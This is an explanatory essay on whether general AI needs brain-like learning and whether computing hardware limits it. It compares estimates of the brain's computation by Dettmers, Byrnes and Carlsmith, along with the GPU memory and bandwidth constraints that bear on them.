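# Does general AI need brain-like learning, and is hardware what holds it back?

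## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and they disagree about how far away it is and what obstacles remain. Two claims come up often in that debate. The hardware claim is that computing power limits progress towards AGI. The brain-likeness claim is that a machine must learn the way a brain does to be generally intelligent.

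People often treat these claims as one because evidence for both comes from the brain. It is the only working example of general intelligence, so researchers use it to estimate how much computation intelligence takes and to guess what kind of learning produces it. But either claim could be true without the other. General AI might need brain-like learning but run on a cheap computer, or it might work quite unlike a brain and need a data centre.

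The hardware claim also has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, computing power is the binding constraint, meaning that more of it would currently speed progress more than additional data, ideas or researchers would. The binding constraint can change over time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages of memory chips were slowing the field and that something else would probably take their place. In the strong form, physics prevents any conventional computer from achieving AGI. A chip shortage supports only the weak form, because it ends once factories make enough chips.

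### Compute

Compute is the total amount of calculation a task uses. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. A chip that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s for a million seconds (about twelve days) performs 10^20 FLOP. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many operations at once.

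Training compute is the computation used to make a system learn, and running compute is the computation used to operate it afterwards. The two can differ enormously, so "AGI needs a lot of compute" is ambiguous. A system might need a vast cluster to train but only a desktop machine to run. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, deals mainly with running compute. Byrnes notes that the ratio of training to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower when estimated from brains than when extrapolated from language models, and says he has no great explanation for the gap. Researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which existing machines could already run AGI and only the right algorithm is missing.

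### Neurons and neural networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends out its own. When the voltage in its cell body rises far enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a fibre called the axon to many small endings. There the pulse releases chemicals, which cross a tiny gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron. This junction is called a synapse. The chemicals open channels for charged particles, making the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Most synapses sit on dendrites, the branching fibres that lead to the cell body. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who works on running neural networks efficiently, puts the adult brain at 86 billion neurons and about 10 trillion synapses, and calls these figures conservative (*The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, 2015). Byrnes works with 100 trillion synapses. Dettmers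 also gives a range of 5,000 to 15,000 synapses for each neuron in the cerebrum, which holds about a quarter of all neurons, and that range fits the higher number better.

An artificial neural network borrows the outline of this arrangement. Each of its units computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are signals from other units, the w's are weights that play the part of synapse strengths, b is an offset, and f is a simple function, for example one that turns negative sums into zero. Dettmers draws the same parallel: the amount of chemical released and the number of receptors that catch it together act like a weight. The likeness is loose, though. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, so a real neuron does more than add up its inputs. ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* describes an experiment in which a group at the Hebrew University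 of Jerusalem trained a network to imitate a single simulated neuron. They concluded that the neuron was as complex as a whole network of five to eight layers.

Training is the process that sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The network receives an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and computes an output. A formula called the loss, L, measures how far the output is from the right answer. The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

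w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the network, is the standard way to find these derivatives. Training a large language model repeats the procedure over an enormous body of text, so it takes far more computation than producing one answer. Developers normally hold the weights fixed while people use the system.

### Four positions

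Dettmers accepts both claims. In a 2020 comment on the LessWrong forum, he wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers", because limits on heat, chip size and communication would stop them far short of the brain. He allowed that machines might surpass the brain in some respects, but thought that such an intelligence would differ too much from human talent to be "AGI in the general sense". His brain-likeness claim therefore depends on how he defines AGI, and is mostly about what the machine can do, not about whether it must learn in a particular way. He restated the hardware claim in the December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, where he estimated that scaling had perhaps one or two years left. Other hardware specialists disagree. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Dan Fu, who writes low-level software for GPUs, countered that the field still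 leaves a great deal of performance unused.

People who hold the scaling view accept the hardware claim and reject the brain-likeness claim. They expect known kinds of network to reach AGI once developers make them large enough and train them with enough compute, whether or not the result resembles a brain. The field's history gave them some reason to expect this. According to CSET's *AI and Compute*, a report from a Georgetown University policy centre, the compute used by top models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and image classification researchers found that more compute reliably improved performance.

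Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, reasoned along these lines in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), a discussion in which forum members posted their expected dates for AGI. If transformative AI needed less than five orders of magnitude more compute, he expected it within about five years. If it needed more than seven, he expected it to depend on new ideas. He gave a 30% chance that existing methods would be enough.

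Others think the hardware is already good enough and the missing piece is an algorithm of the kind brains use. The pseudonymous writer lsusr, in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, considers four possible obstacles to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability): data, hardware, software difficulty, and missing theory. He rules out data because the internet holds more of it than a human genome and a human lifetime combined. He rules out hardware because he doubts that more of it would bring existing algorithms to human level, and software difficulty on what he calls gut instinct. That leaves missing theory, by which he means an account of how mammalian brains work.

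If more hardware would not rescue today's algorithms, then something else is missing, but hardware could still be a limit, because a better algorithm might need more of it than anyone has. The missing theory also doesn't have to come from the brain. One commenter replied that if the brain's core algorithm turned out to be incredibly complicated, "we could make something else".

Byrnes reaches a similar position with more explicit numbers. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, assuming that someone already knows how to build it and has spent a few years making it efficient. He is "quite confident" that AGI of this calibre needs important new ideas. He expects brains to be a good guide to them because, when people propose some other structure for intelligence, he usually thinks that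 the brain already uses it or has a better design. This claim about where to look for ideas is weaker than the claim that no other design could work.

One can also deny both claims. Byrnes quotes 2018 remarks by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who observed that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. Christiano found it "quite conceivable" that a system only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people at those tasks. A commenter on Byrnes's earlier reply to Dettmers, *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, said that programmers can use shortcuts where evolution produced brute-force solutions. One such shortcut is the fast Fourier transform, a mathematical method that greatly reduces the computation needed for some kinds of filtering. AGI might then need little computation and also be unlike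 a brain. The support for this is thin, since chess is a narrow task and Christiano himself said that nobody knows how much harder science is.

| | AGI must be brain-like | AGI need not be brain-like |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute holds AGI back** | Dettmers: chips cannot match the brain, and a machine unlike the brain would not be general | The scaling view: larger versions of known networks will do (Kokotajlo gave this 30% in 2020) |
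| **Compute does not hold AGI back** | lsusr and Byrnes: present hardware is probably enough, and the missing ideas are ones that brains use | Christiano, as a possibility: a small system designed for science could outdo people |

### What counts as AGI

Where a person falls in this table depends partly on what they mean by AGI, as Dettmers's 2020 comment shows most clearly. He required a system that makes no "silly" mistakes and responds as a competent human would. He saw quantum computers as the only possible route to such a system, with the probability peaking around 2035 to 2037, and predicted that AGI would never come if quantum computing failed. But he said that if AGI could make "stupid mistakes" and only had to solve problems better than humans on average, he would be "pretty much in line" with Ethan Perez's forecast.

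Perez's forecast in the same thread was far more optimistic. His definition, from the forecasting site Metaculus, amounted to a single model that can see, talk, act and reason. He gave a 25% chance that developers would build one by scaling and combining existing techniques, between 2024 and 2037, with a median of 2029. He got the 25% by multiplying his probabilities for human-level language (3/4), then vision (2/3), then the ability to act (1/2). He assigned the other 75% to a future that needs fundamental breakthroughs, and spread that probability evenly over the century, with some left for after 2100.

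Perez also wrote that his figures for the limits of scaling came mostly from conversations with Dettmers. So the two men had much the same picture of the hardware, but one called AGI impossible on ordinary computers and the other gave it a fair chance by 2037, mostly because they defined AGI differently.

The other forecasts in the thread varied just as widely. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, a review by one of its organisers, reports 14 forecasts with median dates from June 2030 to after 2100. The organisers defined the question loosely, and participants chose their own criteria. One required an AI better at every task than any human living in 2020, and gave it about a 21% chance of arriving before 2100. When he later considered an AI better than humans at any game, the date seemed much closer.

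Byrnes noticed that the choice of bar can also affect which of the two claims looks true, with a lower bar favouring the scaling view and a higher one favouring his own. Metaculus forecasters expected human-parity AGI to need several thousand times more compute to run than he expected, even though their bar was much lower than von Neumann. He tentatively suggested that a very large language model might pass the easier test by brute force, in which case compute would matter a great deal and new ideas much less. On this explanation, the harder test would require new ideas, which might also let the system run on little compute.

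The same thing happens in more recent arguments. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the field 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had already arrived. Huang's test was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. *The AI Race*, a paper arguing that current neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, sets a demanding standard, requiring a system to remember the problems it has met before and not repeat its mistakes.

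### What it means to be like a brain

"Brain-like" is as loose a term as "AGI". A machine could resemble a brain at four levels:

- Its material: it could consist of living cells, or of hardware that reproduces their physics and chemistry.
- Its circuits: it could connect its units in the patterns that neurons form, on any material.
- Its learning rule: it could change its connections by the same procedure that changes synapses.
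- Its way of gathering experience: it could learn as a child does, by looking, moving and talking to people, from a limited amount of each.

A system can match the brain at one level and differ from it at another. In 2015 Dettmers judged that a neuron's architecture is similar to that of a convolutional network, which passes the same small filters over a whole image. But he also judged the brain's learning algorithms to be very different from those of deep learning. Perez's route to AGI started with language, then added vision and then action, roughly the reverse of the order in which infants develop these abilities. He did not mention changing the learning rule.

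Byrnes's case that AGI could need little computing power depends on understanding the brain's learning algorithm and writing it directly for silicon, without simulating the cells that carry it out. A laptop can multiply two numbers in one step, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. His other example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted an exact software copy struggled to run it in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Less exact copies had played the games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that skipping the simulation of neurons reduces the computation needed by a factor of perhaps 100, and acknowledges that he offers no justification for the figure.

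An argument about one level therefore does not carry over to another. The Hebrew University result shows that a single neuron is hard to imitate, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the brain cell by cell, but not that AGI needs units of that complexity. Dettmers's point about how densely the brain packs its computation concerns material, and a machine could fall short of that density and still use the brain's learning rule. If neuroscientists proved that real neurons cannot carry out backpropagation, engineers could still use it. And if children learn language from far fewer words than a language model reads, the cause could be their learning rule, the circuits they are born with, or the kind of experience they get, so an engineer cannot tell from the comparison alone which of these to copy.

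## How much computation the human brain performs

Nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly, because neurons don't do arithmetic on stored numbers. Researchers instead estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same work. Dettmers estimated about 10^21 in 2015, while Byrnes argued in 2023 that 10^14, ten million times less, would be more than enough. Both started from the same anatomy and multiplied similar kinds of numbers, so we can find the source of the gap by comparing their factors one at a time.

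### Dettmers's estimate

Dettmers thought that a neuron worked much like a small convolutional network, so he estimated the cost of running one such network for every neuron in the brain. His total is

86 billion × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The terms are:

- 86 billion: the number of neurons.
- 200: the number of times per second that the computer updates each neuron.
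- 10,000 × 5: the synapses on a typical neuron, times five because the effect of a signal lingers and the computer has to look back over five time steps.
- 5 × 50 × 5: fifty dendrites with five branches each, times another five time steps. The branches matter because each can produce its own spike.

Dettmers based his five time steps on psychology. People need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. But five video frames last about 170 milliseconds, while five updates at 200 per second last only 25 milliseconds, so his number of time steps is inconsistent with his update rate.

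He multiplied the number of synapses by the number of branches because he modelled the spread of charged particles through the dendrites as a convolution, an operation that combines each input with its neighbours in space and time. Brain simulations already use a method that calculates this spread with less computation. He rejected that method because standard training methods can't easily learn its parameters, and he thought a model of the brain had to be able to form memories.

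Multiplying the synapse and branch terms, rather than adding them, greatly raises the estimate for some cells. About 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, each with only about 15 inputs. The cerebellum also contains about 100 million Purkinje cells, each with about 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites. With these figures, Dettmers's formula gives about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for all the granule cells and 5 × 10^20 for all the Purkinje cells. Roughly one neuron in a thousand would then account for almost half of his total. Adding the terms would reduce the Purkinje figure to about 10^16.

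Dettmers called his result a lower bound because the formula has no term for learning, for the signals that travel from the cell body back into the dendrites, or for glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). It also omits the proteins and genes that change how a neuron responds over minutes and hours. He thought the backward signals alone might almost double the total.

### Byrnes's objections

In a 2021 reply, Byrnes accepted the neuron count and had no strong objection to 200 updates per second, but he rejected most of the rest. Multiplying 10,000 synapses by 250 branches means doing a separate calculation for every pair of synapse and branch. But each synapse sits on only one branch, and it affects distant branches only through the combined activity of its own branch, such as whether that dendrite has spiked. A program could therefore process each synapse once and then each branch once, which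 would take 10,000 + 250 calculations instead of 2.5 million, or about 240 times fewer.

Byrnes also objected to the two factors of five for past time steps, which together multiply the cost by 25. A program doesn't have to re-examine old inputs if it keeps a running record of their effect. In the simplest case, it could update a neuron's voltage V with

V ← λV + x

where x is the new input and λ is the fraction of the old voltage that remains. One stored number then carries the fading influence of every earlier input. Real neurons may need several such numbers, but Byrnes thought that the factor should be closer to 1 than to 25.

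His last objection was that in a typical time step, most synapses haven't carried a signal for hundreds of milliseconds. Skipping them cuts the computation by roughly another factor of ten.

These three savings multiply to about 60,000, close to Byrnes's rough figure of 50,000. Dividing Dettmers's total by 50,000 gives 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but Byrnes asked readers not to treat this as his estimate. He was arguing that 10^21 was too high, and he had no estimate of his own at the time. In a note added in December 2025, he said he was more confident than ever in these objections.

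### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, summarised a long investigation for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith's background is in philosophy, and he consulted more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to the "mechanistic method", which estimates how much computation is needed to model the signals cells send each other. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals the cell sends out. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

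The main calculation is

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spike per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough to add a synapse's weight to a running total, and the higher figure allows for complications. Carlsmith separately estimates that computing whether a neuron fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of that range would be enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents that cross a cell's membrane, for each neuron. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that level of detail unnecessary.

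He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, though he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. He doubts that other forms of signalling, such as gases that diffuse between cells and electric fields that affect neighbouring neurons, would add much to the total, because each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to what the brain does than ordinary spikes.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* starts from Carlsmith's calculation and lowers the estimate. Byrnes traces the figure of 10^15 synapses partly to an unexplained number in a talk, and prefers 10^14. He also thinks that 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1. He counts 1 FLOP for each spike, citing a model in which the synapses and dendrites of a cortical neuron do little more than combine signals with logical ANDs and ORs. His estimate is therefore 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s,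 before the further reductions he expects.

| | Dettmers (2015) | Carlsmith (2020) | Byrnes (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 8.6 × 10^14 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^14 |
| Events per synapse per second | 200 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| FLOP per event | 6,250 | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^21 | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^13 to 10^14 |

The synapse count implied by Dettmers's formula is 86 times the total he gives elsewhere in the same post, but it falls within Carlsmith's range, so it explains little of their disagreement. Much of the disagreement comes from the second row, where Dettmers counts operations at every synapse 200 times a second whether or not a signal has arrived, while Carlsmith counts them only when one arrives. The rest comes from the 6,250 operations Dettmers assigns to each event, which Byrnes attacked.

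An estimate that counts only spikes might leave out some of the computation needed for learning. David Dalrymple (davidad), a researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, argued on X for about 1,000 FLOP per second at each synapse, a thousand times more than Byrnes allows. How a synapse changes strength depends on the timing of spikes to within about 10 milliseconds, and Dalrymple thinks that each small compartment of a neuron keeps track of about ten quantities that change about 100 times a second. With 10^14 synapses, his figure gives 10^17 FLOP/s. Many experts dismiss slow processes inside the cell because they can't affect what the brain is computing at that instant, but Dalrymple replies that they could still affect what it learns. He said his estimate would be much lower for a system that only had to use what it already knew.

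The Hebrew University experiment described earlier also suggests higher estimates. Carlsmith notes that using such a deep network for every neuron in the brain could take about 10^21 FLOP/s, the same as Dettmers's total. But this figure is based on one model that successfully imitated a neuron, and a model that needs much less computation might reproduce the parts of the neuron's behavior that matter.

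### Other ways to estimate it

Carlsmith's functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up the computation required to the size of the whole brain. The classic example is the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does would take 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

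Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can, for example, anticipate movement and adjust to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately may need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. He is very unsure how much computation those networks would need at full size, and they may use far more than the task requires.

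Estimates based on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, are lower. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, so recognising ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can, would take 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The true figure should be higher by some unknown amount, because the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and classifiers make mistakes that people don't.

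A third method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. Landauer's principle, a law of physics, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If the brain has to erase at least one bit to do one FLOP's worth of computation, it can't perform more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

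Real neurons operate far above this limit. Carlsmith's report cites an estimate that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy. Byrnes adds that much of this energy isn't used for computation. For example, an axon without insulation uses energy along its whole length just to move a spike from one place to another.

The communication method compares how brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a benchmark that measures how many times per second a computer can send a signal across a connection in a large network. A brain can't run the benchmark, but researchers can estimate how many signals cross its synapses each second. AI Impacts puts this between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14. The few computers it compared performed about 1.7 billion crossings per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform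 about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio, since brains and computers have very different designs, and Carlsmith says he hasn't vetted these estimates.

In Open Philanthropy's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software. He puts the probability that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. For comparison, he lists a V100, a GPU that cost about $10,000 in 2020, at up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17. If his best guess is right, the hardware to run a human-level system existed by 2020.

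Carlsmith says that people should not put much weight on these numbers, and neuroscience supports his caution. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also cites a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, but still couldn't meaningfully explain how it processed information. If those methods work poorly on a chip that engineers fully understand, neuroscientists could be wrong about which details of a neuron matter.

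### Simulating a brain and running its algorithm

The computation needed to simulate a brain depends heavily on how much detail the simulation includes. Open Philanthropy's report quotes figures that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008, which range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of how groups of neurons behave to 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation seemed to think that a faithful copy would need a level of detail that requires between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. All of these figures are for the same brain, so they can't all be the amount of computation that thinking requires.

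Much of the brain's biological detail keeps its cells alive or makes up for the limits of living tissue. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone, then a scientist at Google DeepMind, said that capturing everything a brain does would mean capturing its biological upkeep too. Carlsmith was interested only in what he calls a task-functional model, which must perform the same tasks as a person but can work differently inside.

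Byrnes goes further and leaves out the neurons, because simulating them would add unnecessary computation, just as a laptop multiplies more slowly if it simulates a pocket calculator. In a note added to the post in December 2025, he mentions a program that simulates every transistor in very old video games. In 2011, the fastest PC available couldn't run the 1972 game *Pong* this way in real time.

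Byrnes also gives the example of rhythms. The brain produces them with circuits so complicated that neuroscientists have struggled for generations to understand them, while a programmer can just write y = sin(ωt). He also thinks that the cerebellum, which has over half of the brain's neurons, exists mostly to compensate for how slowly signals travel along nerves. If he is right, a computer with fast wires could do without most of it. Dettmers, by contrast, believes that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computing.

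These examples only help if the brain's learning algorithm is simple enough for someone to understand and rewrite. Dettmers considers that assumption naive. He points out that the brain contains hundreds of types of neuron, and that evolution has preserved some circuits for hundreds of millions of years, which suggests that their details matter. Byrnes answers that people can learn rocket engineering even though nothing like it existed when the brain evolved, so the brain's method of learning can only rely on very general facts, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of smaller things. He doubts that an algorithm this general could be impossibly complicated, although what it learns might be.

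Byrnes admits that this argument rests on intuition. The argument applies only to the learning algorithm, and using the knowledge that a trained brain has built up might still take a lot of computation. His hundredfold saving remains a guess until someone finds the algorithm.

### Running it on one graphics card

Byrnes uses the Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, as his test case. It performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, slightly less than his figure of 10^14. He regards 10^14 as a very conservative upper bound, because it doesn't include the saving from dropping the neurons. If that saving were a factor of 100, the card would be about 80 times as fast as needed.

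Jacob Cannell, an AI writer whose comments led Byrnes to lower his headline probabilities a little, objected that the card reaches this speed only for dense matrix multiplication, in which nearly every number in a large grid contributes to the result. The brain's connections are sparse, meaning that each neuron connects to a small fraction of the others. If a GPU treats the network as a dense grid, most of its operations are multiplications by zero. Cannell estimated that the grid for the cortex would have at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses, and that the GPU would have to process it 100 times a second, which takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

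He also argued that the card would have too little memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can fetch stored numbers. Running one copy of a brain-like network means fetching each weight for a single use. At about one byte per operation, 10^14 operations a second need 10^14 bytes a second, and the RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12. By this argument, a network with one weight for each synapse would need about 100 cards, however fast each card could multiply.

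Byrnes replies that a computer doesn't need a weight for each synapse, because the brain stores far less information than its 10^14 synapses suggest. He reasons that about a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and facts. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would fit into 100 GB after compression and holds 100 times more of this knowledge than any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up 1 GB, and the whole cortex would hold 10 GB. As a check, a person would collect 10 GB by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seems to him, if anything, too high.

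Ten gigabytes is about 10^11 bits, or one bit for every thousand synapses. Byrnes suggests the ratio is so low because synapses perform calculations as well as store information. If the brain uses one fact in a thousand calculations, it may need a thousand synapses for it. The visual cortex also has to learn to detect edges separately for every small patch of the visual field, while a convolutional network learns one edge detector and uses it everywhere.

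In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American man who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the text of the books alone would take about 3 GB when compressed, and Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. The correction matters because an RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, which is enough for 10 GB but not for 100 GB.

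Byrnes kept his 75% estimate anyway, saying his other figures left enough margin. One hundred gigabytes is an upper limit, and a real system might need much less. The PC could also keep most of the information in its main memory. The card can fetch data from there at only about 30 GB/s, so reading all 100 GB would take over three seconds, whereas the card could read 10 GB of its own memory 100 times a second. Whether fetching from main memory is fast enough depends on how much of its knowledge a mind uses at once. Byrnes thinks it uses very little, since people often fail to recall something until a friend reminds them. If he is wrong, five such cards would hold the full 100 GB.

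Cannell has a more basic objection to the memory argument. He agrees that the brain probably holds much less than 10^14 bytes of information, but says that compressing information makes it slower to use. In his example, a neural network stores a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but a computer has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. A search tree takes up much more space but finds the colour in a few steps. The brain's huge number of synapses might save computation in the same way, in which case compressing its knowledge into 10 GB would raise the number of FLOP/s required.

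Byrnes tested this against GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. If the brain's bulky storage saved computation, GPT-3 should need more FLOP than the brain for a similar amount of thinking. He estimated that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, and that a third of a second of work by the language areas of the cortex takes 3 × 10^12, ten times as much. Cannell redid the estimate with slightly different assumptions and found the two roughly equal. Neither result shows the large saving that Cannell's objection requires, but the comparison assumes that one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about as much as one human thought, even though a pass produces only a short word or part of a word.

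The memory a system needs for learning also differs from the memory it needs to store what it knows. Byrnes conceded in 2024 that he had been sloppy about this distinction. He now suspects that a brain tracks a huge number of tentative ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one of them builds up. An AGI that keeps learning while in use might need memory for such ideas too. He expects them to matter in fewer than 1% of the brain's signals, but he lists memory among the most likely reasons his conclusion could be badly wrong. Counting synapses instead of information would bring the requirement to between 10 and 100 terabytes.

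A commenter who designs AI hardware estimated what that would cost. He assumed 68 trillion connections at one byte each, which would require 68 terabytes of memory. That would take 960 A100s, data-centre GPUs that cost about $25,000 each. The GPUs would cost $24 million, and the whole machine perhaps $50 million. On this estimate, human-level AGI would not run on a gaming PC, but large AI companies could easily afford the hardware.

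### Upper and lower bounds

All the estimates based on the brain's mechanisms concern an amount of computation that would be enough, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to looking at a steel bridge and working out how many bricks would do the same job. If the answer is 100,000, a better design might still use far fewer. Similarly, a simulation that matched a person at 10^21 FLOP/s would prove that 10^21 is enough, but it wouldn't show that 10^15 is too little.

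To show that AGI is impossible on ordinary computers, Dettmers instead has to show that no program could do the brain's work with much less computation than the brain uses. His formula leaves out some of the brain's processes, which makes his figure a lower bound on the computation needed to simulate the brain completely, but AGI doesn't require a complete simulation.

He has a separate argument that could fill the gap. Brains use a lot of energy, and he says each species has almost exactly as many neurons as its diet can support, so evolution should have removed any waste. Paul Christiano similarly suggested to Carlsmith that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods may be close to the most efficient possible and may use most of the brain's resources. If so, the brain's computation would be close to the minimum for those tasks.

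But brains evolved under different limits from those engineers face. Calories were scarce, whereas a chip that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, by Byrnes's arithmetic. Brains also had to be made of slow cells, fit inside a skull, and evolve from earlier brains rather than start from a new design. And science is too recent for brains to have evolved to do it. A machine could therefore do some kinds of thinking with fewer operations than a brain, although these differences don't show how many fewer.

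An upper bound holds only if somebody has the right software. If his estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, Byrnes thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. The first AGI could then need far more computation than a brain, even if a better program could have run on a gaming PC.

Firm lower bounds exist, but they are tiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He added that human programmers might manage it on a home computer from 1995 after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. He finds it plausible that the 286 is too slow for real-time vision, which takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every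 frame. The chip can also address only 16 MB of memory, which Byrnes suspects is too little to hold enough knowledge of the world.

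## Physical limits on chips and computing clusters

A machine can match a brain's computation only if engineers can build and power enough hardware, and Dettmers thinks they have almost run out of ways to improve it. His December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that moving data takes more resources than doing arithmetic on it, and that GPUs no longer improve in performance per cost. It concludes that further progress in AI therefore needs exponentially growing resources, and that this growth will become physically infeasible within one or two years.

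### Moving data

A conventional computer keeps data in memory and does arithmetic in separate circuits, so it has to move numbers out of memory before it can use them. Engineers call the resulting delay the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician who described this design in 1945.

Dettmers illustrates the problem with caches, the small memories on the chip. A processor usually has three levels of cache, all using the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are further from the arithmetic circuits. He says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. One reason is that a wire's resistance and capacitance both increase with its length, and the delay depends on their product. Designers can place amplifiers along a long wire so that the delay grows only in proportion to length, but the amplifiers use space and power.

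Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but data movement only a little more efficient. According to Dettmers, memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. He thinks that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations per second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough to make it useful.

A commenter on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* attributes the bottleneck to geometry. A square chip with sides of length L has room for arithmetic circuitry proportional to L², but its connections to the outside cross its edges, so their number is proportional to L. Doubling L quadruples the circuitry but only doubles the connections. The commenter says that several start-ups tried to avoid the problem by putting far more memory on the chip, and that their investors lost a lot of money.

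NVIDIA's published specifications show the gap widening. The table compares the V100, from 2017, with the H100, from 2022. The V100 price is the one Carlsmith used. The H100 price is a typical figure, since buyers have paid from about $25,000 to $40,000.

| | V100 | H100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.25 × 10^14 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 7.9 times |
| Bytes fetched from memory per second | 9.0 × 10^11 | 3.35 × 10^12 | 3.7 times |
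| Operations per byte fetched | 139 | 295 | 2.1 times |
| Maximum power | 300 W | 700 W | 2.3 times |
| Approximate price | $10,000 | $30,000 | 3 times |

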